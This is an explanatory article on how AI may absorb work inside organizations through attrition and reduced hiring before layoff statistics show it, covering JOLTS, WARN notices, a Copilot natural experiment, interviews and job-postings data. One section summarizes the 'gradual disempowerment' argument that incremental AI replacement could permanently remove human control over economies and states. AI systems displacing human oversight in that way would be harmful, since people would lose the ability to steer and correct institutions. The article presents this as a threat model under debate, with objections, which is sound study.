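# Early signs that AI is taking over work inside organizations before layoffs show it

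## What does it mean for AI to take over a function without layoffs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over a large part of an organization's work without the employer laying anyone off. The employer does not replace employees who resign or retire, cancels planned hires, lets contracts with outside workers run out, and spends some of the savings on software. After a few years, fewer people do the same amount of work. This change shows up in layoff figures late or not at all, so anyone who wants early signs has to look at job postings, payroll records, logs of what people ask AI systems to do, spending on AI, the number of staff who report to each manager, and companies' statements about their own plans.

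Some people are interested in these signs because they worry about jobs, especially for young people who cannot find a first one. Others study the risks of AI and have a larger worry, that people may lose their influence over economies and governments through a long series of small replacements. Both concerns start with *absorption*, a rise in the share of a function's work that AI does, whether or not anyone's job ends. A *function* is a continuing piece of an organization's work, such as invoice checking, customer support or code testing, whoever or whatever does it.

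### One department over three years

A hypothetical US manufacturer has 600 full-time employees at a single site. Its accounts department checks and pays 20,000 supplier invoices a month, and the volume is the same three years later. At the start, 40 employees and 10 workers from a temporary help agency do this work.

In the first year the company buys an AI system that reads invoices and matches them with purchase orders. By December the system does about a tenth of the department's work, measured by the hours people used to spend on it. Five clerks resign that year and the company hires five replacements, which personnel managers call *backfill*. The department uses the saved hours to reduce overtime. It still has 40 employees and 10 agency workers, so an outsider would notice no change.

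In the second year, AI's share reaches 30%. Five more clerks resign and one retires, and this time the company fills only one of the six posts, which leaves 35 employees. It also cancels two new posts that it had budgeted for but not yet advertised. The agency's contract ends in the autumn, and the company doesn't renew it. In the third year, AI's share rises to 40%. Three people resign and two retire, and the company replaces none of them. The finance director, satisfied with the system's error rate, also lets it approve invoices under $5,000 without human review.

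Twenty fewer people now work on invoices, though the company dismissed no one. Ten left when the agency's contract ended. The other ten left through *attrition*, which means that people resign, retire or die and the employer does not replace them.

Who does the tasks, how many people have jobs, where the money goes and who decides are separate matters, and in this department they changed at different times. Tasks began to move to AI in the first year, but employment didn't fall until the second. Spending shifted after that, though not all of it went to software. If an agency worker costs $50,000 a year and an employee $70,000, the company ends up paying $1.2 million a year less for people, and the AI supplier might receive a third of that. People made the decisions until the third year, when the finance director handed a small share of them to AI. These changes can happen in a different order.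 A company may freeze hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, so employment falls before any task has moved. A bank may let software set credit limits while its staff do nearly everything else. Even an accurate measure of one change is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

The department is invented, but parts of the US economy resemble it. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services together make up over 40% of US output and have kept growing, while employment in them has fallen since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market (*Axios Macro*, 2026). *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a later report by the institute and a group named RAISE US. The report estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend and attributed the gap to employers not hiring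 rather than to layoffs.

That figure is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and a line extending the growth of 2005–19, so it depends on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued. The report also names two causes unrelated to AI, higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. Absorption would produce rising output with falling employment, but so would a company slowly correcting for having hired too many people in 2021.

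### The argument about gradual disempowerment

People outside the company may have no reason to mind, so long as the clerks who left found other work. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many changes of this sort, none of them alarming, could add up to a permanent loss of human control over the institutions that people live under.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot run without people. A company needs workers, who then have wages to spend, so other companies produce what workers want. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than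 it seems to, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. Their nearest example is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to respond to its citizens.

Competition then reduces this dependence on people. Once AI does a task more cheaply or faster, an organization that keeps people on it, or keeps people checking every decision, falls behind rivals that do not. Even the expectation that AI will soon do a job can reduce the dependence, because employers have less reason to train people for the job and young people have less reason to learn it. Fewer capable people are then available when an organization chooses between people and AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The two posts that the invented manufacturer removed from its budget would be a small example.

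No one appears to lose control at any step. The argument involves no AI system that seeks power or disobeys, and it doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. Managers, officials and consumers each do what suits them locally. People may even grow richer through investments or government payments while their share of the decisions shrinks. Changes in one area also spread to others, since companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, with no means of getting it back.

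The paper describes a chain of mechanisms but does not measure how far along it any country has gone. It also gives a reason not to accept the argument too quickly, which is that labor's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century despite repeated waves of mechanization. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at almost any mental task, including the ones they would move on to. The argument depends heavily on this reply, because if people keep finding work that institutions need from them, institutions will still depend on people, but for different work.

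Others dispute the predicted catastrophe more than the claim that AI will take over work. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, says in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain how likely such an outcome is, and it gives several reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people deal with the problem as it arises. AI systems that are not scheming against anyone may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. And some futures in which people hold less power might still be good. Someone could accept all three reasons and still expect AI to absorb most of the work in most accounts departments.

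The hypothetical department illustrates only the early part of the argument. Having twenty fewer jobs is evidence that this one institution needs fewer people than it did. But its thirty remaining employees still run it, and the finance director could withdraw the approval rule tomorrow. Determining whether people have lost influence requires separate measures, such as the share of major decisions that AI systems make.

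A process this slow and local is hard to notice without indicators. Reporters, unions and legislators can respond to a mass layoff because it happens on a particular date, but the change in the accounts department happens gradually. The finance director knows about only one department, and twenty lost jobs are too few to show up in a national statistician's totals. By the time the totals change, the people who knew how to do the work by hand have left, and competitors' lower costs make it expensive to bring them back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore list detection and measurement among the first things to work on, and ask in particular for early warning indicators of feedback loops.

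### What the main US layoff figures count

The fullest official source on hiring and departures in the United States is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs every month among about 21,000 workplaces. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* sorts *separations*, meaning all ends of employment, into three kinds. Quits are voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers. Layoffs and discharges are departures initiated by the employer, including firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs as well as ordinary layoffs. Retirements count as "other separations", along with deaths, disability and moves to another site of the same firm. Hires are all additions to the payroll during the month. The bureau divides each number by total employment to get a rate.

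A job counts as an opening only if a specific position exists with work available, the job can start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A post that a manager has left empty and stopped trying to fill fails the last condition, so it isn't counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* explain that openings are counted at a single point in time, while hires and separations are counted over the whole month. A vacancy that opens on the 3rd and is filled on the 20th is therefore counted as a hire but never as an opening.

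The figures come out about a month after the period they cover. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the October 2026 figures, released on 1 December, put hires at 3.4% of employment, quits at 2.1%, and layoffs and discharges at 1%, close to their historic low. The bureau revises each month's first estimate a month later, and the previous five years of estimates once a year.

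Data on claims for unemployment benefits arrive much faster. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) reported the number of new claims for the week ending 29 November five days later. Speed is the main reason to watch these data, since a new claim is only a stand-in for a layoff. ABC News, in *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), reported that claims in the last full week of November 2026 were at their lowest level in 57 years, but an economist at the financial firm Jefferies warned that the Thanksgiving holiday makes that week's number hard to trust. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Department of Labor issued no weekly release from 2 October to 13 November. The Standard, in *US weekly jobless claims fall amid steady labor market conditions*, noted that claims have not always risen when companies announced layoffs.

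The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* requires employers with 100 or more full-time employees to give written notice 60 days before a plant closing or mass layoff to the workers or their union, the state, and the local government. The thresholds are high. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of an operating unit within it, in which at least 50 people lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff must affect at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 who make up at least 33% of the staff there. Smaller rounds count together if they fall within 90 days of each other, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. Voluntary departures and retirements do not count as job losses, and the law exempts job losses at the end of a project for which the employer hired people temporarily.

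For the manufacturer with 600 employees, a third of the staff is about 200 people, so it could lay off 150 across the site without sending a notice, as long as it closed no unit. Federal law would also let it dismiss all 40 employees of the accounts department at once without notice if it cut nowhere else that season. The Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs* notes that some states have their own plant-closure laws, and that the department has no role in seeking damages for workers who received no warning. Those workers have to sue, for at most 60 days' back pay and benefits, and an employer may prefer that risk to the publicity of a notice.

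The table sets the events of the three years against the three sources, supposing that the site belongs to the JOLTS sample.

| Event in the accounts department | JOLTS | Unemployment claims | WARN notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 people resign | 13 quits | Few or none; people who resign seldom qualify for benefits | None |
| 3 people retire | 3 other separations | None | None |
| The company backfills 6 posts | 6 hires, and an opening if recruiting runs past the end of a month | None | None |
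| The company leaves 10 posts empty | Nothing once recruiting stops | None | None |
| The company drops 2 planned posts | Nothing | None | None |
| The agency's contract ends | Nothing from the manufacturer; possibly discharges from the agency | Possibly claims by the agency's workers | None |
| AI's share of the work rises to 40% | Nothing | None | None |
| AI begins to approve small invoices | Nothing | None | None |

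The agency workers come closest to being an exception. JOLTS counts them under the agency that employs them, not the company where they work. If the agency has no other placement for them and lets them go, JOLTS records ten discharges in a different industry, with no link to invoices or AI. The manufacturer reports no layoffs in any of the 36 months.

JOLTS still captures some of the change, however. The department's hires fall from five to one to none, while its separations are five, six and five. Comparing the two for this one workplace would show that it is shrinking. The same comparison is much harder to interpret nationally, because hiring slows for many reasons. Economists speak of a "low-hire, low-fire" market, and ABC News attributed the weak job growth of 2025 to high interest rates and unpredictable trade policy.

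### Leading indicators and how to test them

Forecasters call a measure a *leading indicator* if it moves before the outcome they want to forecast, a coincident indicator if it moves with it, and a lagging indicator if it moves afterwards. The same measure can lead one outcome and lag another. A WARN notice leads a mass layoff by 60 days, but if the layoff happened because AI had been taking over the work for two years, the notice lags the start of absorption by nearly two years. Unemployment claims are a useful early sign of a recession because employers dismiss people in a recession. They would be a poor early sign of absorption in the accounts department, where nobody was dismissed and absorption was mostly complete by the third year.

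Any proposed indicator of absorption therefore needs to pass four tests. One is *lead time*, the interval between the signal and the outcome, minus the publication delay. Recorded use of the AI system would have changed about a year before the department's headcount did, which is early enough to be useful. A signal that comes three weeks before the outcome is useless if the data take a month to publish, because they appear after the outcome.

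The next is the rate of *false alarms*, signals that aren't followed by the outcome they are supposed to predict. A different company might have bought the same AI system, used it just as heavily, and then hired more clerks because it could now handle invoices for other firms. Its heavy use would have wrongly predicted a fall in employment. An indicator with an excellent lead time can still be worthless if it produces too many false alarms, and people can easily miss this problem when they review only the cases in which jobs disappeared.

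*Coverage* refers to whose work a measure includes. JOLTS covers nearly every kind of employer outside farming, but it collects only six numbers from each workplace: employment, openings, hires, quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations. It doesn't record occupation, so a company that loses ten clerks and gains ten engineers reports no net change in employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* handbook describes a workplace as generally a single physical location, so the data don't distinguish departments within it. WARN notices don't cover small employers.

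Separating AI from other causes is the hardest thing for a measure to do. The JOLTS form has no question about why anyone left or why a post stayed empty. Employers do sometimes name AI when they announce layoffs, but they have their own reasons for what they say. The job openings rate fell from a peak of 7.5% in March 2022 to 4% in December 2025, but the decline can't simply be credited to AI, because it began eight months before the release of ChatGPT, which brought the technology to the general public. By October 2026, the rate had climbed back to 4.6%, even though AI systems were far more capable than a year earlier. Much of that month's increase, as Irwin pointed out, came from finance and insurance, with 162,000 more openings, and professional and business services, with 108,000 more, which are among the fields where AI seems most able to replace workers.

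## How does work move to AI when nobody is dismissed?

The size of an organization's staff follows a simple equation:

*staff next year = staff this year − leavers + hires*

An employer who wants fewer people can dismiss some, which adds to the leavers, or can hire fewer people than leave.

The table shows a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees over three years under three hiring policies. Under each policy, 12% of employees resign or retire each year and nobody is dismissed.

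| Hiring policy | Staff after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Hires over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every leaver | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Replace half | 940 | 884 | 831 | 169 |
| Replace none | 880 | 774 | 681 | 0 |

Each year the staff shrinks by the share of people who leave, multiplied by the share of leavers the company does not replace. If 12% leave and the company replaces half of them, the staff shrinks by 6%. A 12% leaving rate is modest compared with the national quits rate of 2.1% a month, which is equivalent to about a quarter of all employees a year, though turnover varies widely between industries.

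Absorption is even harder to see in a growing company. Suppose the same company's output and workload both grow by 10% a year. After three years it would normally need 1,331 people. If AI does the extra work, the company can stay at 1,000 and never create the other 331 posts. It still replaces its leavers, so it makes 360 hires over the three years, about half of the roughly 728 it would otherwise have made. AI then does a quarter of the work, but the number of employees has not changed.

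### The limit that attrition sets

Attrition can only go so fast. A company that dismisses nobody cannot shrink by more than the share of people who leave, so there is a ceiling on how much of its employees' work AI can take over in a year before some of them have nothing to do:

*ceiling = 1 − (1 − leaving rate) ÷ (1 + output growth)*

If 12% of employees leave each year without being replaced and output stays flat, a company can move at most 12% of the work that people still do to AI each year without layoffs. If output grows by 10% a year, that limit rises to 20%. A company of 1,000 that kept up that pace for three years would have 681 employees, a third more output, and AI doing 49% of the work.

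The ceiling on how much work can move to AI without dismissals falls quickly in a downturn, because output shrinks and fewer people quit. If output drops by 5% and only 8% of staff leave, the ceiling is about 3%. Avoiding dismissals also requires that the people who leave are the ones whose work AI has taken over. If AI takes over invoicing but engineers resign instead of invoice clerks, the company has to retrain the clerks or dismiss them.

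Hiring freezes can reduce attrition. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, point out that when hiring slows at many firms, employees have fewer outside jobs to move to and less power to bargain over pay. An employer who counted on 12% of staff leaving each year might find that only 8% do. If the company in the table replaced no one, it would have 779 people after three years instead of 681, and it would have to dismiss nearly 100 to reach its target. A low quits rate can therefore be an early sign of layoffs at firms where AI is taking over work quickly. It is a poor sign on its own, since people also stay in their jobs when mortgage rates are high or they fear a recession.

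### Why employers cut hiring first

Dismissing someone attracts attention and costs money in severance pay, legal advice and sometimes a lawsuit. Leaving a post empty avoids both, and the applicant who would have got the job never learns that it existed. Neely (2026) notes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation and leaves nobody in a position to object.

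Employees also know things the company has not written down. An experienced invoice clerk knows which supplier tends to bill twice and whom to call about it. An employer still unsure how often the AI system makes mistakes has good reason to keep the people who can spot them. Morale matters too, because staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs to a new system have little incentive to help make it work.

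A manager may also leave a post empty because AI might soon be able to do the job, even if it hasn't done any of the work yet. Suppose recruiting and training a clerk costs $15,000, dismissing one costs $10,000, and the manager sees a 40% chance that AI will be able to do the job in a year. Hiring now carries an expected loss of 40% of $25,000, or $10,000. Unless the clerk's first year is worth at least $10,000 more than the clerk's pay, the manager does better to wait. The company can still hire later if AI can't do the job.

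These considerations make it likely that work will start moving to AI without dismissals, but they all matter less when dismissals would save a lot of money, when the company is short of cash, or when it can close a whole department at once.

### A natural experiment at 5,414 firms

Lindsey Raymond, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research have produced the best evidence so far that firms behave this way. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing code. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where firms store and manage their software, began selling this version of Copilot to large organizations in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational firms that were already GitHub customers and that employ 45 million people, including 38% of programmers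 in the United States. They used GitHub's records to identify which firms had bought Copilot and when. The data company Revelio Labs supplied monthly counts of staff, hires and departures from January 2021 to June 2025, drawn mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that never did gives contradictory answers. After November 2022, the buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the non-buyers', but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%, so AI appears to destroy jobs by one measure and create them by the other. Both numbers mostly reflect the technology boom of 2021, when the future buyers' hiring rose unusually fast before falling back toward that of other firms. Technical hiring across the sample had begun to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale to these firms.

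Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by comparing firms whose scheduled GitHub contract review had arrived with firms that were still waiting for theirs. In a large firm, programmers cannot install new software without approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers. Those people already met to review the GitHub contract, so a review was an easy time to consider Copilot as well. The contracts set the review dates before Copilot went on sale, so the timing of a firm's review should have had little to do with its plans for hiring or for AI.

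A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for one, so the review dates did shift adoption. Over the same year, monthly hiring of technical workers fell by 7.6% relative to the waiting firms. That figure is an average over all reviewed firms, including the many that the review did not prompt to buy Copilot.

Only about one firm in five bought Copilot earlier because of the review. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect at those firms must have been about five times the average. Dividing the fall in hiring (0.079 on the logarithmic scale that Raymond and Dillon use) by the rise in adoption (0.193) gives 0.41, or a fall of about 34% in monthly hiring. The same method applied to quarterly data gives their headline result, a 29% fall in technical hiring among firms that adopted because of the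 review.

The 29% estimate is much less certain than the 7.6% estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so it includes zero. The interval for the 7.6% fall narrowly excludes zero, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Departures rose by an estimated 2.9%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 12%. This measure combines resignations with dismissals, so a drop in resignations could have hidden a few extra layoffs, but not a wave of them. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests that they wanted fewer workers rather than that they had trouble finding them.

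### Why staff totals did not show it

Before Copilot, the average firm in the sample made about 55 technical hires a quarter. A 29% fall brings that down to 39. The 16 missing hires are less than 0.2% of a workforce of about 8,000, too few to distinguish from normal quarterly changes in total staff.

Even among technical employees, where the change is easier to see, Raymond and Dillon could not detect it in headcount after a year. Averaged over all reviewed firms, the hiring shortfall came to about 1.35 people a month, or 16 over the year. The average firm has 823 technical employees, so this should have lowered technical headcount by about 2%. They estimated a fall of 1.6%, well within the margin of error. They calculate that the gap would have to reach about 3.5%, after roughly two years at the same pace, before their data could confirm it. Researchers with records from thousands of firms,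 looking at exactly the right occupations, would thus see the change in hiring a year or so before they could see it in headcount.

Almost all of the fall in hiring was among junior staff in code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon scored technical roles by how much of the work, as employees described it before Copilot, consisted of writing, testing and fixing code. Software engineering scored highest, at 47%, and design engineering lowest, at 5%. Hiring did not fall for junior staff as a whole, and code-heavy roles as a whole saw no larger fall than other roles. Among firms induced to adopt, quarterly hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40%, with no detectable change for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cuts this to 52%.

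Firms also became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. New hires at that level had about 1.3 more years of experience than before, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior programmer's tasks are easier to separate from the rest of the job and hand over, while a senior engineer's coding is tied to design decisions and responsibility for other teams. An exposure score for the whole occupation, which estimates how much of its work AI could do, would not have shown this difference between junior and senior engineers. A later section covers studies of youth employment that look for the same difference in payroll records.

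### How far the result can carry

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budget rounds, when firms cut hiring anyway. To check this, Raymond and Dillon looked at reviews from before Copilot existed and found no fall in hiring afterward. They also found no decline in the hiring of accountants, whom a general hiring freeze would have affected too. Allowing for different trends by firm size or industry barely changed the estimates. These are good tests, but the one on earlier reviews could follow firms for only two quarters, and the effect in the main study was clearest in the third and fourth.

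The study cannot show whether firms hired less because Copilot had already saved work or because managers expected it to. If expectations were the main reason, using the 29% to measure how much work had moved to AI would overstate the shift, and firms could resume some of the hiring if the tool disappointed.

The study also does not show that AI caused most of the slump in technology hiring. Average quarterly technical hiring in the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, which matches the headline estimate by coincidence. If each firm with a review had only the small average effect, Copilot accounts for 10% of that slump. If the larger effect holds only for the firms that the review induced to adopt, the share is 19%. It reaches 51% only if every adopter responded as strongly as those firms did. Other possible causes include higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic hiring and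 changes in the tax treatment of software research. Junior programmers whom these firms turned away may also have found work at smaller companies outside the sample.

The firms are large and, on average, 47 years old, and smaller ones might expand faster when software becomes cheaper to write. The data also stop in mid-2025, when Copilot mostly completed code as a person typed. Agents that can carry out programming tasks with many steps could have stronger effects or reach more senior staff.

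Microsoft employs one of the paper's two authors and owns GitHub, whose product they studied. The other author acknowledges a Microsoft Research fellowship. The paper states that its content does not necessarily represent Microsoft's official views. It is hard to say which result Microsoft would have preferred, since evidence that its product lets customers hire fewer people would appeal to some of them but embarrass the company publicly. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the analysis because they do not have GitHub's contract records. However, other software vendors have similar contract cycles, and Raymond and Dillon suggest that researchers use them to study later AI products in the same way.

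### What managers told Anthropic

Interviews can reveal posts that managers decided not to create, which administrative data cannot show. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews that the company's researchers conducted at 58 businesses using its AI model, Claude. According to Neely's account of the results, two-thirds of the businesses were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from posts left empty after people resigned.

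In the headcount equation, posts left empty reduce the number of staff, so the change will eventually appear in payroll records. Growth without hiring leaves the number of staff unchanged, and the only evidence is a manager's belief about how many people the company would have employed without AI. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese report on the study from 虎嗅网, recounts that one startup said it would need four times as many people. Nobody can check that number, because without AI the startup might have taken on less work instead of hiring those people.

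One of the companies cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending those queries. Ten of the companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to help introduce it. Nine cut back on outsourcing, which shows up in spending before it shows up in employment.

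Every company in the study had chosen to pay for Claude, and companies that tried it and gave up are missing. The researchers picked the sample for its range, from hedge funds to trucking firms. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they stress it does not represent the economy. "Two-thirds" therefore describes about 39 companies and cannot serve as an estimate for any larger group. Managers may also prefer to tell an interviewer about growth than about dismissals, though the interviews were anonymous. The finding still deserves some weight, mainly because it agrees with Raymond and Dillon, who used entirely different data that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

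AI can also take over work without managers knowing. One executive interviewed found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they had gained walking their dogs. If this is common, AI may be doing a growing share of the work at companies whose managers have no reason yet to change their hiring plans.

Anthropic's workforce fits the general pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents grew. By August 2026, employee-directed agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Few other companies are likely to use agents that much, and a fast-growing AI developer can change its mix of hires without shrinking.

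### What earlier automation did

Raymond and Dillon compare their result with two studies of industrial automation in Europe. In Germany, robots mostly hurt young people trying to enter the labor market, while in the Netherlands, automation displaced workers who already had jobs. The early effect of Copilot looks like the German case. How employers adjust depends on the technology and on each country's labor institutions, so a pattern found among large multinational firms may not hold elsewhere.

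The investment bank Goldman Sachs poses a more serious challenge in its report of 22 October 2026, which 赵 summarizes for Chinese readers in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*. The bank examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including telephone operators, typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% within five years. The annual hiring rate fell in 13 of the occupations, by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the separation rate rose in 19, by an average of 3.8 points. From these rates, Goldman Sachs concluded that 17 of the 25 shrank more because people left than because employers hired less. It recommends watching AI-related layoffs as a frequently updated signal and warns that hiring plans alone may react too slowly.

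That is close to the opposite of what the Copilot study suggests, and attrition rates make it more puzzling. A fall of 25% in five years is only 5.6% a year. A company that loses 12% of its staff annually could manage that by leaving about half of the empty posts unfilled, with no rise in departures. The number of photo processors, by contrast, fell by almost 60%, or about 16% a year, which is more than ordinary attrition could explain at such a company.

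Part of the explanation may be that separations include resignations. People who see that typing pools have no future may leave before they are dismissed. Averages over an occupation also hide how unevenly the losses fall. A photo laboratory that closes dismisses everyone at once, even if the occupation as a whole is shrinking slowly. Goldman Sachs also chose these occupations because technology had greatly reduced demand for them, so they are a guide to the worst-hit jobs rather than typical ones. However, its estimates for the whole economy show a similar pattern. Each 1% rise in productivity from new technology went with a cumulative rise of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the rate of job loss, compared with a fall of about 0.2 points in the hiring rate.

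Goldman Sachs found that technology shocks usually appeared first in job losses and only then in slower hiring, 赵 reports. The bank saw this order both in the 25 occupations and in its models of industries and the whole economy. The order would be the reverse if the two bodies of evidence described successive stages, with hiring falling in the first year or so and departures following once the technology was good enough. The evidence may differ because the technologies had different effects on work. Digital photography removed much of the need for photo processing, whereas the early Copilot helped programmers with one part of their job. If that is the reason, the Copilot result is a weak guide to what employers will do when AI can replace most of an occupation's work. Goldman Sachs also found that automation disrupts employment more when the economy is weak, as one would expect, since employers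 can cut fewer jobs through attrition in a downturn.

### When layoffs take over

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore when employers only cut hiring and when they also dismiss people. In its small labor market of 300 people and 25 firms, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. A person has to search for openings and typically manages about one application per period, while each AI system applies to five firms. Wages are fixed, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and add posts when they expect to profit from them.

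A firm in the simulation dismisses an employee only if an adequate AI system is available and the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing:

*(wage − cost of AI) × 12 > firing cost*

In Fofanah's main case, where the wage is 1 and the firing cost is 2, dismissing workers pays only when AI costs less than about 83% of the wage. This threshold doesn't apply to an empty post because there is nobody to dismiss. The formula expresses the earlier argument about severance, and it produces a quiet phase whenever AI is competitive with people but not much cheaper.

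| Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | Fewer people employed | Dismissals per run |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.2 | 22 |
| 80% | 20.9 | 22 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 27.7 | 0 |

When AI cost 70% of the wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs than in the same simulation without AI. Fofanah then raised the firing cost until no firm dismissed anyone, and the loss dropped to 5.0. Reduced hiring therefore accounts for 5.0 of the lost jobs and layoffs for the other 7.2. Most dismissed workers found work again, but while looking they competed with other job seekers for openings.

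Employment fell most where there were no dismissals. When AI cost exactly as much as a person, 27.7 fewer people had jobs, entirely because AI systems had filled openings. When AI was cheaper, firms expanded and hired people for some of the new jobs. A labor market without layoffs may therefore be losing more jobs than one with many layoffs. How readily customers buy more when prices fall matters just as much. With AI at 70% of the wage, the loss was 21.6 jobs when demand responded weakly to price and only 0.8 when it responded very strongly.

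Fofanah warns that the parameters are stylized and are not estimates for real markets, but the firing rule still gives a rough idea of how long a quiet phase could last. If AI started out as expensive as a person and its cost fell by 10% a year, layoffs would begin after about 21 months. If the cost halved every year, they would begin after three months. Stronger job protection that raised the firing cost from 2 to 8 would delay layoffs to about ten years in the slow case, but only to 19 months in the fast one.

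The cost in this rule is the cost of having AI fill a whole position, which a tool like Copilot could not do at any price. That may be the main reason the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired fewer juniors and kept the staff they had. If so, firms will keep reducing hiring instead of laying people off as long as AI takes over only parts of jobs. Layoffs could begin soon after AI can do entire jobs, particularly if that happens in a recession, when few people resign and output is falling. Several years of falling hiring and low layoffs would not be evidence that layoffs will remain low.

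## Do job postings fall before jobs do?

An employer that stops replacing people who leave also stops advertising their jobs, so postings at a single company should fall weeks or months before headcount does. It is less certain that an outsider can use the fall as a warning of job losses. The US job openings rate nearly halved between March 2022 and December 2025, but mass job losses had not followed by October 2026, when unemployment was only 4.1%, by Irwin's account.

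### How advertisements become data

Most of the research on AI uses data from Lightcast, one of several companies that collect online job advertisements and sell the data. Lightcast gathers advertisements from company career pages, job boards, and sites that copy listings from elsewhere. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) puts the number of websites at more than 220,000. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) gives 65,000, citing a description from 2018. If both figures are right, some of the growth in postings between the two counts came from Lightcast searching more websites.

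One vacancy may appear on the employer's page and on five job boards. Lightcast tries to recognize the copies, keep one, and record the day the vacancy first appeared. It overcounts openings when it misses copies, and undercounts them when it mistakes separate openings for copies, such as three identical jobs at a warehouse.

Researchers then have to identify the employer behind each posting. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) wanted to follow companies listed on the stock market, so they linked 5,558 employer names, including brands, acronyms, misspellings and subsidiaries, to 3,370 parent companies. A few restaurant and hotel brands remained a problem because their career sites also advertise jobs at independent franchisees.

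Lightcast also codes each posting by occupation, skills, education and required experience. Seniority is the hardest of these to code. Wang and colleagues used a label that marks a posting as junior or senior only if its wording is clear and puts everything else in the middle. Borri and colleagues used probabilities, so a posting with a 70% chance of being junior adds 0.7 to the junior count. By that method, 9.8% of the postings in their sample were junior. But among the postings that stated a minimum experience requirement, 29.3% asked for a year or less, so the share counted as "entry-level" can triple depending on the definition.

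### Four suppliers of postings data

LinkUp takes listings only from employers' own career pages, which avoids most duplicates. Indeed is a job board that publishes an index of the advertisements on its site. Revelio collects both postings and online professional profiles, so its customers can compare the jobs a company advertised with the people who later joined. It also supplied the staff counts for Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot.

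| Supplier | Where its postings come from | Main gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Career pages, job boards and sites that copy listings | Jobs that employers never advertise online | Short for raw counts; about four months for published studies |
| LinkUp | Employers' own career pages | Small employers without such pages | Days |
| Indeed | Advertisements on Indeed | Employers that recruit elsewhere | Days to weeks |
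| Revelio | Online postings, alongside professional profiles | Workers without profiles, who are mostly outside office jobs | Short for postings; longer for staff counts, since people update profiles late |

Liu and Webber published in March 2026 with postings up to November 2025, and Borri and colleagues published in November 2026 with postings up to July. Researchers need those four months to clean the data and test explanations. If postings fell three months before employment did, readers would learn of the fall in postings only after employment had started to drop.

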